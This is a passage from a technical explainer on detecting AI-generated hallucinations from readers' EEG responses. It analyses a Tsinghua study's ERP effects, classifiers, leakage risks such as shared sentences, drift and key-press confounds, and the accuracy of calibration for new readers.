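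At this reading pace, the 200 ms baseline before each word covers the period from 550 to 750 ms after the previous word, when the previous word's P600 may still be under way. If it is, subtracting the baseline adds part of that response to the measured response to the next word, with the opposite sign.

### Labels from the participants' answers

Zhu and colleagues used the key presses to sort the words into three groups:

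- **Recognised hallucination:** a false word in a sentence that the participant judged wrong.
- **Missed hallucination:** a false word in a sentence that the participant accepted.
- **Sound word:** an accurate word that the participant correctly accepted.

Participants gave one answer for the whole sentence, so whether they recognised the false word is inferred from that answer. Suppose the false word in "The dog is carrying a ball" is "ball". A participant who rejects the sentence because they mistakenly remember a cat has missed the error, but "ball" is still labelled a recognised hallucination.

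On average, participants judged 101 of the 120 sentences correctly, or 84.3%, with individual scores ranging from 85 to 112. Participants recognised 90.9% of relation errors, 89.3% of entity errors and 86.2% of attribute errors, but the differences between the types were not statistically significant.

All three percentages are higher than the overall score, so participants must have done worse on the accurate sentences. Weighting each type by its frequency gives a recognition rate of about 88% for hallucinations. For the overall score to be 84.3%, participants must have accepted only about 80% of the accurate sentences. A typical participant therefore recognised about 53 hallucinations and missed 7, and accepted 48 accurate sentences and rejected 12.

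Those 12 sentences belong to none of the three groups, so the comparisons leave them out. Such sentences would still appear in everyday use, and each could cause a false alarm.

### How the averaged responses differed

The researchers chose which parts of the ERP to compare by calculating global field power, which measures how much the voltage varies across the scalp at a given moment and peaks when a component is strong. They placed four time windows around the peaks and compared the average voltage in each window across seven regions of the scalp. The table shows where recognised hallucinations differed from sound words after correction for multiple comparisons.

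| Time after the word | Component | Regions with a significant difference | Largest effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–120 ms | N100 | Right temporal, parietal | 0.16 (parietal) |
| 120–280 ms | P200 | Pre-frontal, frontal, central, left temporal, occipital | 0.41 (frontal) |
| 280–550 ms | N400 | Central, right temporal | 0.39 (central) |
| 550–750 ms | P600 | All except parietal | 0.55 (central) |

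The effect size is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in voltage that the type of word explains once the researcher has removed stable differences between people. With 27 participants and two types of word, it follows from the test statistic *F*:

η² = F / (F + 26)

For the P600 in the central region, F was 31.6, which gives 31.6 / 57.6 = 0.55. The same F means that the average difference between the two types of word was 1.08 times its spread across participants. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 86% of people would show a difference in the expected direction. This is a large effect, but it describes averages over dozens of words, not single responses.

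Zhu and colleagues interpret the four windows as stages. They propose that a false word attracts attention within about 100 ms, stands out as unexpected by 200 ms, is hard to integrate with the remembered picture at 400 ms, and prompts the reader to reconsider the sentence at 600 ms.

The evidence for these stages is uneven. A difference at 50–120 ms is hard to attribute to the word's meaning, because the effect of falsehood in the Nijmegen experiment on Dutch trains began at about 300 ms. The N400 result is unusual because the recordings show no parietal difference in that window (p = 0.56), although Zhu and colleagues note that this component is normally strongest over the central and parietal regions. The late effect in the central region is the clearest of the four.

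A large P600 does not necessarily mean that the reader has found an error. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, words that answered the question evoked a larger P600 than ordinary words, although nothing was wrong with them. These words also evoked a smaller N400, as expected for words that fit well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their participants gave more attention to words that mattered for the task, which in their experiment were the false ones.

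### Turning a response into numbers

A classifier needs a fixed list of measurements, or features, for each word. Zhu and colleagues used 760 features from four regions: central, left temporal, right temporal and occipital (the back of the head). They chose these regions because the ERP comparisons had consistently shown strong effects there.

Some of the features describe the voltage at particular times. The researchers divided each time window into five equal segments so that the classifier could use a wave's shape as well as its average height.

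The other features describe rhythms. EEG contains fluctuations at many speeds, and researchers conventionally divide them into five frequency bands, from delta (below 4 Hz) to gamma (above 30 Hz). For each band, Zhu and colleagues calculated the differential entropy, a measure of how widely the voltage is spread over its possible values. If the voltage follows a bell curve with variance σ², the differential entropy is

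h = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

If the alpha band (8–13 Hz) has a variance of 4 square microvolts after one word and 8 after another, its differential entropy rises from 2.11 to 2.46. Doubling the variance again, to 16, raises the entropy by the same amount, to 2.81. The measure therefore reflects the strength of a rhythm on a compressed scale, which keeps a few very strong rhythms from dominating the classifier.

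The two kinds of feature overlap. Each word stayed on the screen for 750 ms, long enough for only one and a half cycles of a 2 Hz wave, so a slow wave such as the P600 can also raise the value for the delta band.

Zhu and colleagues describe their 760 features as regional, but averaging the signal across each region would produce only 100. Each region would have 25 values, one for each of five frequency bands and one for each of five segments in each of four windows. The full set presumably contains separate values for individual electrodes. In their earlier study, Ye and colleagues averaged each region and had only 69 features per word.

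The number of features matters because each participant recognised only about 53 hallucinations. With far more features than examples, a model can easily find a combination that separates the training examples by chance. Its accuracy on those examples therefore doesn't show that it works, and the researcher must test it on recordings kept out of training.

### The models and the two tests

The main comparison used three models. A support vector machine separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, and in this experiment the boundary could be curved. Gradient-boosted decision trees are a series of simple yes/no rules, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Zhu and colleagues used 100 trees. The attention model was a small neural network that processes the responses to all the words in a sentence together and learns how much weight to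 give each one.

The models had a word-level task, detecting whether a particular word was false, and a sentence-level task, detecting whether a sentence contained a false word without having to locate it.

A model that scores words separately needs a rule for combining the scores into one for the sentence. Ye and colleagues averaged three figures: the highest word score, the mean and the median. For word scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.32 and 0.2, which gives a sentence score of 0.47. One suspicious word therefore raises the sentence score considerably but doesn't determine it alone.

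To measure within-subject accuracy, the researchers divided each participant's data into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. To measure cross-subject accuracy, they trained the model on 26 people and tested it on the remaining one. The within-subject test corresponds to using a monitor calibrated for its reader, and the cross-subject test to using one on a new reader without calibration.

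The table gives the results for recognised hallucinations against sound text.

| Task and model | AUC, same person | AUC, new person | Recall, same person | Recall, new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words: support vector machine | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Words: decision trees | 0.919 | 0.836 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Words: attention model | 0.911 | 0.796 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Sentences: support vector machine | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
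| Sentences: decision trees | 0.965 | 0.853 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Sentences: attention model | 0.967 | 0.985 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The support vector machine had the highest AUC for words, whether it was tested on the person it was trained on or on a new one. The attention model did best on sentences, where it could combine weak evidence from several words.

The model's AUC for sentences was higher for new people than for the people it was trained on, the reverse of the usual pattern. This may be because it had more training data, with recordings from 26 people instead of one. But all 27 participants read the same sentences, so the model may also have learned something about the sentences.

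These figures are far above earlier ones. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, which used the same reading pace and similar kinds of features, the best model reached an AUC of only about 0.65 for finding answer words. Yet the effects on the averaged responses were similar in size. Ye and colleagues' test statistics imply a partial eta squared of 0.39 for the N400 and 0.47 for the P600 in the central region, compared with 0.39 and 0.55 in the newer experiment. The extra features may explain part of the gap, and errors may produce more consistent responses than answers do. But the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.94 without a comparable rise in the underlying effects, which is a reason to check what else the classifier could have used.

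### Why recall can be modest when AUC is high

The support vector machine had a within-subject AUC of 0.939 for words but flagged only 57% of the false words that participants recognised. The two figures are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the share flagged also depends on the threshold.

A classifier usually flags an item when it estimates the probability of an error at more than 50%. That estimate depends on how common errors were in the training data as well as on the recording. Suppose one word in ten in the training data is false, and a certain brain response is six times as likely after a false word as after a correct one. Before the recording, the odds of an error are 1 to 9. The response multiplies them by six, to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%, so the classifier doesn't flag the word, even though it gives the word a much higher probability of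 error than most correct words. If half the words were false, the same response would give odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, and the classifier would flag the word.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the scores of false and sound words form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.94. If one word in ten is false, a 50% threshold catches 54% of the false words and flags 2% of the sound ones. If half the words are false, it catches 86% and flags 14%. Zhu and colleagues do not report the ratio of false to sound words in their word-level test. But most words in a sentence are sound, and a recall of 57% is about what this model would predict in that case.

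At sentence level, the decision trees had an AUC of 0.853 for new readers but caught only 3% of the recognised errors. The rarity of errors cannot explain this, because about half the sentences were false. A likely reason is that a new person's scores are all too low. For example, if that person's false sentences scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and the true ones between 0.1 and 0.3, the AUC would be 1 because every false sentence would score higher than every true one. But recall would be zero because no sentence would reach the threshold of 0.5.

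A lower threshold would catch more errors in both cases. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, the attention model, with an AUC of 0.985 for sentences from new readers, could catch about 94% of recognised errors while flagging 6% of sound sentences. It caught 74% of recognised errors at the threshold the researchers used. A developer would need labelled recordings from the new reader, or another way of adjusting the scores, to find the better threshold.

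Zhu and colleagues report no false-alarm rates alongside these recall figures, so the 93% recall for sentences from a known reader is hard to judge. It could come with very few false alarms, or with enough to make the flags a nuisance.

### The researchers' conclusion and the limits they state

Zhu and colleagues conclude that EEG is "a viable implicit feedback signal" for detecting hallucinations in AI output, at both the word and sentence level. They add that it is reliable only when the reader recognises the error; for missed hallucinations, their classifiers did little or no better than chance. They report a higher AUC for EEG than for the automated detectors they tested. In a plain-language summary for the conference, they write that people detect AI errors through a particular chain of brain processes, and may accept false content when that chain is not fully activated.

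One limit they name is the small number of hallucinated words that each participant read. Collecting more data is expensive because sessions are long and the equipment is not portable. The laboratory conditions also differed from normal reading. Participants sat still in a quiet room and did nothing else, while ordinary readers move, get interrupted, skip words and go back to earlier ones.

The researchers also point out that recognising a hallucination may depend on what the reader already knows, a factor they designed their picture task to minimise. They propose repeating the experiment with specialists in medicine, law and science. They would also like to decode the response while the person is still reading, so that an interface could display a warning. So far, they have analysed the recordings only after the session.

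## Checking that the classifier reads the error and not something else

A classifier can score well without detecting errors. If the false sentences in an experiment are longer than the true ones, a classifier that picks up sentence length will do well in that experiment and fail on other text. *Leakage* occurs when the test data contain information that lets a classifier score well without learning what it is meant to detect. Often the test recordings share something with the training recordings, such as a sentence, a stretch of time or a person, and the shared element reveals the label.

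A researcher can find some of these faults in existing recordings by dividing or scoring them differently. Others require a change to the experiment.

### The same sentences in training and test

All 27 participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment read the same 120 sentences, so in the cross-subject test the classifier had already trained on up to 26 other people's recordings of each test sentence, always with the same label. Long or rare words evoke different brain responses from short or common ones, whether or not they make a sentence false. A classifier could therefore learn to recognize the response to a word such as "ball" and flag it because that word was labeled false in the training data.

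Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, measured how much a similar fault matters in a well-known set of recordings. Ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times, and the classifier had to name each picture's category, such as face or fruit. Of 19 papers that used these recordings, 18 appear to have trained and tested on responses to the same pictures. Kilgallen and colleagues trained each model once, then tested it both on new responses to the pictures used in training and on responses to other pictures. They estimate that testing on the same pictures overstated accuracy by about 4.5% to 7.4%, and by the most for the best models. The models could also decode meaningless categories that the researchers had sorted the pictures into, as long as the same pictures appeared in training and testing.

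The Tsinghua participants read each sentence only once, so repetition cannot raise the within-subject scores in this way. It can still raise the cross-subject scores, because different people read the same sentences, but their responses are less alike than repeated responses from one person. Nobody has measured how much repetition adds to the cross-subject scores.

The remedy is a split that holds out people and sentences together. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, state the rule for models that reconstruct text from brain signals: no person and no piece of text in the test set may appear in the training set. When they divided recordings by person alone, their measure of leaked text was 100% for a set of brain scans and 22.5% for a set of EEG recordings. Applied to the Tsinghua data, with one person and a tenth of the sentences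 held out, their rule gives this division:

| | 108 training sentences | 12 held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 26 training people | 2,808 recordings: train | 312 recordings: discard |
| 1 held-out person | 108 recordings: discard | 12 recordings: test |

The researcher repeats this for all 270 combinations of person and tenth, so that each recording is in the test set once. Each round discards 13% of the data. Yin and colleagues show that any split of this kind must discard some recordings. When different people have read different texts, Yin and colleagues start with one recording of each text and divide these recordings into training and test sets so that no person is in both. They then add every other recording in which a training person read a training text or a test person read a test text.

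Similar sentences must also stay in the same part of the data split. In the Tsinghua experiment, the true and false sentences about one photograph belong in the same tenth. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which decodes sentences from the brain activity of people typing them, does this automatically. It scores the similarity of every pair of sentences by the words they share, groups those that score above 0.5, and assigns whole groups to training or test.

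Even with this split, a classifier can pass the test by learning other differences between the words instead of detecting errors. This can happen if the false word is always a noun, number or colour near the end of the sentence, while the correct words include "the" and "is", because the same pattern holds in new sentences. To check for this, the researcher can train a classifier on word length, frequency and position alone. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the EEG classifier may be using the same information. The surest control is to make each critical word true for half the readers and false for the other half. For example, half could see a photograph of a dog with a ball before reading "ball", and the other half a photograph of a dog with a stick.

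### Neighbouring recordings from one session

EEG recordings made close together in time resemble each other, whatever the person is looking at, because skin potentials drift and people tire. In 2017, a group led by Concetto Spampinato reported that a classifier could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was seeing. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But the six participants saw 50 pictures of one kind in a row, then 50 of the next, so each test picture appeared within seconds of training pictures of the same kind.

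Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, repeated the experiment with one person, showing the pictures once in blocks and once in random order. In random order, accuracy fell to chance. They then gave each stretch of the randomly ordered recording an arbitrary label, and some classifiers recovered these labels almost perfectly when slow drift remained in the data. In the original recordings, a single millisecond from a random moment was enough for 93% accuracy, although a brain response to a picture takes hundreds of milliseconds. When they filtered out the slow waves, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 93% in their rerun to about 30%.

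The original group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that drift had inflated the result, and reported about 50% accuracy after filtering. They blamed the rest of the discrepancy on Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted more than 23 minutes instead of about 4 and had no reported breaks. A bored participant responds little to the pictures, so drift dominates the recording. Palazzo and colleagues also examined the blank screens between blocks. They argued that if a classifier could identify a block by its drift, it should assign each blank period to a neighbouring block, but it did so only slightly more often than chance.

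In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could succeed without any brain activity. They put electrode caps on ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour, and cut the recordings into 40 imaginary blocks. A simple neural network identified the block with 88.8% accuracy. They also copied two other experimental designs, in which several stretches of recording share a label. Accuracy on those designs fell to chance when they kept whole stretches out of training.

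The watermelon recordings show that drift alone can produce scores as high as the disputed one, but not that drift accounts for all of that score. The 50% that remains after filtering is hard to interpret because each person saw each kind of object in only one block, so holding out a block also removes that kind of object from the person's training data. Training on five people and testing on the sixth avoids this problem. Li and colleagues found chance accuracy when they did this, but signals from a new person are harder for any classifier.

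The pattern of a classifier's mistakes can show that it has learned something other than the intended signal. In one set of EEG recordings of handwriting, a classifier often confused neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, as well as letters with similar shapes. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that the classifier may have learned when each letter was written, if participants wrote them in alphabetical order.

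Information specific to a person, as well as to a moment, can leak between the training and test data. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) tested two medical classifiers in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, first with recordings from the same patients in training and test, then with separate patients.

| Task | Accuracy, shared patients | Accuracy, separate patients |
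|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or milder memory complaints | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Epileptic seizure or no seizure | 79.1% | 65.1% |

In the Alzheimer's task, each patient has only one label, so the classifier can recognise the patient and repeat the diagnosis. In the seizure task, every patient contributes both kinds of recording, so this shortcut doesn't work, which may be why accuracy fell less. Error detection resembles the seizure task, since every reader sees both true and false sentences. Of the 63 published studies that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed, only 17 clearly kept training and test patients separate. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* notes that no advance in architecture can correct a split that puts the same participants in both sets.

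The cross-subject test in the Tsinghua experiment passes this check because the training and test recordings come from different people. The within-subject test is less certain. Each participant chose a random seed that set the order of the stimulus categories, so true and false sentences were probably mixed, though the description doesn't rule out long runs of one category. The researchers also cut out one second of EEG per word, from 200 ms before it appeared to 800 ms after, but a new word appeared every 750 ms, so neighbouring stretches overlap by 250 ms. *Deep learning approaches for EEG-based healthcare applications* lists such overlap as a common source of leakage. Zhu and colleagues do not state whether they kept all the words from one sentence in the same tenth of the data. If they didn't, the same 250 ms of EEG could appear in both training and test.

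### Eyes, muscles and the key press

A reader who notices a mistake may blink, frown or look away, and these movements produce voltages that EEG electrodes pick up. A classifier trained on those voltages may detect errors well in the laboratory, but it is detecting movements that a camera or eye tracker could capture more cheaply.

Zhu and colleagues list filtering and a change of reference electrode among their cleaning steps, but nothing that removes eye or muscle signals. They did not use electrodes at the front of the head, which lie closest to the eyes, and this offers some protection from eye signals. But their temporal electrodes lie over muscles that close the jaw, and some of their features came from the gamma band, where muscle activity is strong. A researcher can check whether eye and muscle signals could explain the result by training a classifier on eye and muscle channels alone.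 If it does about as well as the full classifier, the EEG result shows little about the brain.

The key press is harder to exclude, because the brain prepares a movement before making it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues, who classified satisfaction with AI-generated images, ended their recordings 0.3 seconds before the press. Accuracy peaked at about 80% between two and one seconds before the press, then declined as the movement approached. Leaving out the frontal electrodes reduced accuracy most, from 80.7% to 75.9%, while leaving out the central ones, which lie over the brain's movement areas, reduced it least.

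These results are good evidence that finger movements did not drive the classifier, but weaker evidence that eye movements did not, because the frontal electrodes that mattered most are also nearest the eyes.

In the Tsinghua experiment, participants pressed a key after the last word, but they could start preparing earlier. Someone who spots a false word in the middle of a sentence knows the answer at once, while someone who has found nothing wrong must wait for the last word, which might still be false. The EEG recorded during false sentences could therefore show more preparation for movement than the EEG recorded during true ones. The largest P600 difference was in the central region, where such preparation would appear.

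To prevent this, the experimenter can assign the keys at random on each trial and show the assignment only after the sentence has ended. The reader may already have decided on an answer by then, but cannot prepare to move a particular finger until the assignment appears.

### When errors are rare

A classifier can have high accuracy without detecting any errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 words are false. A classifier that labels every word as true is 95% accurate. One that flags 40 of the 50 false words, but also mistakenly flags 95 of the 950 true ones, is only 89.5% accurate.

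| | Always "sound" | Flags some words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |

The useless classifier has the higher accuracy, but its balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of sound items left unflagged) shows that it can't tell errors from sound items, as does its AUC of 0.5.

In the Tsinghua study, Zhu and colleagues trained a support vector machine to separate missed errors from sound words, and its recall was zero for both known and new readers. When they trained it to separate recognised errors from missed ones, it found 100% of the recognised errors. Both results fit a classifier that always gives the more common answer. Readers recognised about 88% of the false sentences, so a classifier that calls every false sentence "recognised" is right about 88% of the time and has perfect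 recall. The AUC for these comparisons was close to 0.5, which confirms that the classifier had learned almost nothing.

A researcher can counter the imbalance by giving the classifier's mistakes on the rare class more weight during training. Copying the rare examples has a similar effect, but the researcher needs to split the data first, or copies of the same recording can end up in both the training and test sets.

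### When the label is the reader's answer

The main Tsinghua comparison keeps only sentences that the participant judged correctly. For a typical participant, the 120 sentences divide as follows:

| | Reader answered "wrong" | Reader answered "right" |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence | 53: used as recognised errors | 7: missed errors |
| True sentence | 12: left out | 48: used as sound sentences |

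In the two groups compared, the reader rejected every false sentence and accepted every true one, so at sentence level the label is identical to the reader's answer. The classifier may detect that the reader noticed a mismatch with the photograph, or it may detect the decision to answer "wrong" and the confidence and preparation that accompany it. The AUC would be the same in both cases. This is an inference from the published design, and Zhu and colleagues do not discuss it.

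Missed errors provide a partial test of whether the classifiers decode the reader's answer. The reader accepted these errors, so a classifier that decodes the answer should easily separate them from recognised errors. The classifiers in the experiment could not, with sentence-level AUCs between 0.47 and 0.51 for this comparison. This seems to count equally against the idea that they decode the answer and the idea that they decode recognition, since both differ between the two groups. Seven missed errors per person are too few to train on, which may explain the within-subject result. The cross-subject test had about 180 to train on, so the shortage is a less convincing explanation there.

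The true sentences that readers wrongly rejected would be more informative. There are about 12 per person, or more than 300 in all, and the researchers could analyse them without new recordings. If a classifier flags these sentences as often as recognised errors, it is detecting the reader's judgement, whether or not that judgement is correct. If it flags them much less often, actual mismatches must differ in some way from those the reader mistakenly perceived.

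A classifier that detects readers' verdicts could still be useful to someone who cannot press a key, but most readers can give the same verdict more easily by pressing one. EEG is promising because it might work while people simply read, without being asked to judge. To test that, an experimenter could have people read the sentences for another purpose, such as answering questions about the scene, and only afterwards ask which sentences were false.

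### The researchers' own test for leakage

Zhu and colleagues checked for one kind of leakage. They had chosen the four brain regions for their classifier after comparing responses across all participants, including those they later used for testing, which can favour regions that happen to work in the test data. When they repeated the selection separately within each training set, they got the same main regions each time, and classification performance did not change significantly. They conclude that leakage did not drive their results.

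The test rules out only a large benefit from choosing features on the test data. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found this fault in every study it reviewed that selected features. The test meets none of the five checks above. A classifier that recognises sentences, jaw tension or the reader's decision could draw on the same brain regions in every training set and still pass.

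In the same appendix, Zhu and colleagues suggest that EEG outperformed automated detectors partly because the signals came from responses averaged over 27 participants. If the classifier received these averages in that comparison, they included data from the person who was supposed to be held out, and a single reader's EEG could not reproduce the result. The wording may just be loose, but the AUC in that comparison, 0.931, also differs from the main results, where the same model scored 0.985 for sentences and 0.796 for words with new readers.

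### Checklist

| Before trusting a score | Tsinghua experiment |
|---|---|
| Hold out people and sentences together, and use the same words in true and false versions | Cross-subject test held out people only |
| Mix true and false items at random, and keep overlapping recordings in one set | Met across people; unclear within one person |
| Remove eye and muscle signals, and reveal the answer keys only after the sentence | Filtering only; key assignment not described |
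| Report recall together with the false-alarm rate, not accuracy alone | AUC and recall, but no false-alarm rate |
| Include sentences the reader misjudged, and score the classifier against both the truth and the answer | Tested missed errors; left out rejected true sentences |
| Choose features using the training data only | Met in a repeat analysis |

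## Accuracy for a known reader and for a new one

A classifier trained on one person's EEG usually performs worse on another person's. In the Tsinghua experiment, the support vector machine's AUC for single words fell from 0.94 for a known reader to 0.86 for a new one. The size of this drop determines whether new readers can use the monitor immediately or a developer must first record a training session with each of them.

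### Why recordings differ between people and between days

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in brain anatomy, electrode placement, mental strategy and noise.

Anatomy affects where on the scalp a response appears and how large it is. The pyramidal cells that produce the signal stand at right angles to the surface of the cortex, which is deeply folded. Cells on the crown of a fold point at the scalp directly above them, while those on its side wall point sideways and produce their strongest voltage at electrodes some distance away. Because the folds differ between people, a response that is largest at a central electrode in one person may be largest further back in another. A thick skull also weakens the voltage that reaches the electrodes.

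EEG recordings from the same person differ from one day to the next because the cap sits in a slightly different place each time and the electrical contact between electrode and skin varies.

The timing of the response matters too. Suppose a response has the shape of a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the classifier looks for it at the moment when it peaked in the training group. If a new reader's response comes *d* milliseconds later, its overlap with the expected shape shrinks to

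overlap = exp(−d² / 4s²)

With s = 50 ms, a delay of 50 ms leaves 78% of the overlap, and a delay of 100 ms leaves 37%. The reader has noticed the error just as clearly, but their brain signal matches the pattern the classifier detects much less closely.

A reader's strategy can cause such delays. In the picture task, one reader might memorise a list of objects and react as soon as the wrong noun appears, while another might keep a general impression and decide at the end of the sentence. Fatigue changes the background rhythms and can weaken the response. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants about three minutes of rest between 12-minute blocks and asked how alert they felt. The average was 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. A reader who had spent an afternoon checking documents would probably be less alert.

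Each Tsinghua participant came for a single session, so the within-subject results measure accuracy for a known reader on the same day, with the cap in the same position. On another day, that reader's accuracy could be closer to a new reader's.

### What calibration costs

To calibrate a monitor, the developer records the new reader's responses to items with known answers and uses them to train or adjust the classifier. With ten-word sentences, the Tsinghua procedure yields about 53 recognised errors in half an hour, so recording 20 would take about 45 sentences, or 11 minutes, in addition to the half-hour setup. Zhang and colleagues needed five 12-minute blocks to record 130 trials per person, and used at most 100 of them.

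Calibrating on ordinary AI output would take far longer. If one sentence in twenty were false, the reader would have to read about 455 sentences, which takes almost two hours, to recognise 20 errors. The developer therefore has to plant errors in the calibration text and then raise the threshold for ordinary text, where errors are rarer.

Calibration can also fail. *ERP-XTTN* (Wyman and Hirshfield, 2026) cites earlier work in which the standard procedure produced no working classifier for a considerable share of users.

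### An odd result in the Tsinghua experiment

For whole sentences, the attention model had a higher AUC with new readers than with known ones, but a lower recall.

A shifted threshold could explain the fall in recall. If the scores of false and sound sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.967 and recall of 93% for known readers imply a false-alarm rate of about 13%, while the AUC of 0.985 and recall of 74% for new readers imply a rate below 1%. In that case, the model's scores were lower overall for new readers, so it missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. The shift depends on the model, since recall fell only from 90% to 82% for a simpler neural network that Zhu and colleagues tested.

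The rise in AUC is harder to explain. More training data probably helped, since the model learned from about 2,600 sentence recordings in the cross-subject test and only about 90 in the within-subject test. But the cross-subject test also had more training data for single words, and there the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80.

Shared sentences would explain the pattern better, because recognising a sentence can help only in the cross-subject test. The attention model also receives one set of measurements per word, so it may be able to detect how many words a sentence has. That count alone would narrow down which of the 120 sentences the person was reading.

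The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Hold out sentences as well as people, and train on 1, 5, 13 and 26 people | AUC rises as the number of people grows |
| Shared sentences | Test new readers on familiar and unfamiliar sentences, with equally large training sets | AUC is clearly lower for unfamiliar sentences |
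| Shifted threshold | Measure false alarms, then reset the threshold with a few labelled sentences from the new reader | False alarms are rare at first, and recall recovers after the reset |

All of these tests could use the existing recordings. More than one of the explanations may be true.

### How well other brain responses carry over

Classifiers for error-related potentials have a longer record with new people. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from 12 observers in their robot experiment, testing their classifier on each person after training it on the other eleven. They report cross-subject accuracy of 70% to 90% for most observers, but only slightly better than chance for some.

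Wyman and Hirshfield ran a broader comparison under conditions close to everyday use. They tested five methods on nine sets of recordings, holding out one person at a time. They used only three electrodes and a filter that uses no future data, because a live monitor cannot wait for it. They also kept every participant in the 40-person datasets, including those the original researchers had excluded for noisy recordings or poor performance. The table gives the best AUC of any method for five of the nine sets.

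| Response | People | Trials per person | Best AUC for a new person (± spread between people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to one's own mistake | 40 | 401 | 0.87 ± 0.09 |
| ErrP, human–robot interaction dataset | 11 | 483 | 0.86 ± 0.10 |
| ErrP, BNCI dataset | 6 | 1,073 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| P300 (response to a target) | 40 | 200 | 0.72 ± 0.09 |
| N400 (unrelated or related word) | 40 | 120 | 0.59 ± 0.09 |

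The N400 was the hardest response to classify, with accuracy barely above chance. All five methods ranked the datasets in almost the same order, so the difficulty seems to come more from the signal and the task than from the classifier. This is a problem for detecting false statements, because the N400 is one of the main signals used to detect them.

It also makes the Tsinghua cross-subject AUC of 0.86 for words look surprisingly high. The two results are not directly comparable. The Tsinghua classifiers used many more electrodes, and the P600 may have contributed a good deal. Wyman and Hirshfield also removed fluctuations slower than 1 Hz, which could have weakened a slow wave like the N400. All five methods did better with every available electrode. Still, the gap between 0.59 and 0.86 is large enough to justify repeating the Tsinghua test with new sentences.

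The spread between people matters as much as the average. With a mean AUC of 0.86 and a spread of 0.10, a new user could easily have an AUC of 0.76, so someone choosing a monitor for a particular reader needs that reader's own score.

Wyman and Hirshfield used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for everyone and suggest that this reduced accuracy, because balanced accuracy was lower than AUC for every method. That comparison is weak evidence, since balanced accuracy is normally lower than AUC even at the best threshold. Their own classifier had an AUC of 0.837 on the human–robot recordings. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy is about 76%. The classifier reached 76.6%, so the fixed threshold apparently reduced accuracy very little on those recordings.

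They also averaged the recordings that the classifier mislabeled. The false alarms had nearly the same waveform as genuine error responses, only smaller. Some of these may be real reactions to something other than an error, and calibration would not remove them.

It is unclear whether the published accuracy for satisfaction with AI-generated images applies to new people. Zhang and colleagues report results for each of the ten participants in their Brain–LLM Interface Dataset, averaging 80.4%, but do not state whether they kept the test participants out of training. They also write that "performance without subject-specific calibration is still limited", so a developer should treat their main result as the accuracy for known users.

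Even a test on separate people can overstate accuracy. A popular benchmark for error detection contains recordings of 26 people who used a brain-controlled speller and saw whether it had picked the right letter. Data from 16 of them is used for training and data from the other 10 for testing. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) points out that an established protocol for this benchmark also uses the ten test people to choose when to stop training, so the reported score is the best of many attempts on the test set. *NeurDuo-EEG* instead reserves 15% of the training group's trials for this choice.

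### Aligning people to a common reference

One way to reduce the differences between people is to rescale each person's recordings before the classifier receives them. A common method, Euclidean alignment, needs no labels. It works as follows:

1. Record a batch of trials from the new reader. Write each trial as a table X, with one row per electrode and one column per moment, after subtracting each row's average.
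2. For each trial, calculate the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ/T, where T is the number of moments. It contains the strength of the signal at each electrode and how closely each pair of electrodes rises and falls together.
3. Average these matrices over the batch to get the reader's reference matrix R.
4. Replace every trial X with R^(−1/2) X.

After the last step, every person has the same average covariance matrix, in which each electrode has a variance of 1 and no two electrodes are correlated. The developer trains the classifier on recordings aligned this way and aligns each new reader's recordings before use.

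With a single electrode, the method divides the signal by the standard deviation of the background. Suppose reader A has a response of 4 microvolts and a background standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Reader B has a thicker skull, which halves these to 2 and 5 microvolts. After alignment, both responses measure 0.4, so the same threshold works for both readers.

The method corrects for differences in signal strength and in how the signal spreads across the scalp, but not for differences in timing. The reference reflects mostly background activity because the response to a word is so small. A loose electrode or frequent blinking can also distort the reference.

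*Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (2026) explores a learned alternative in which each person's recordings pass through a separate encoder, a small network that translates them into a shared form. With a new reader, it is unclear which existing part of the model to use. The paper reports both an automatic choice and an "oracle" that picks whichever option scores best on the test person. The oracle shows how much a better choice could improve the score, but a developer could not use it with a real reader because it requires the right answers.

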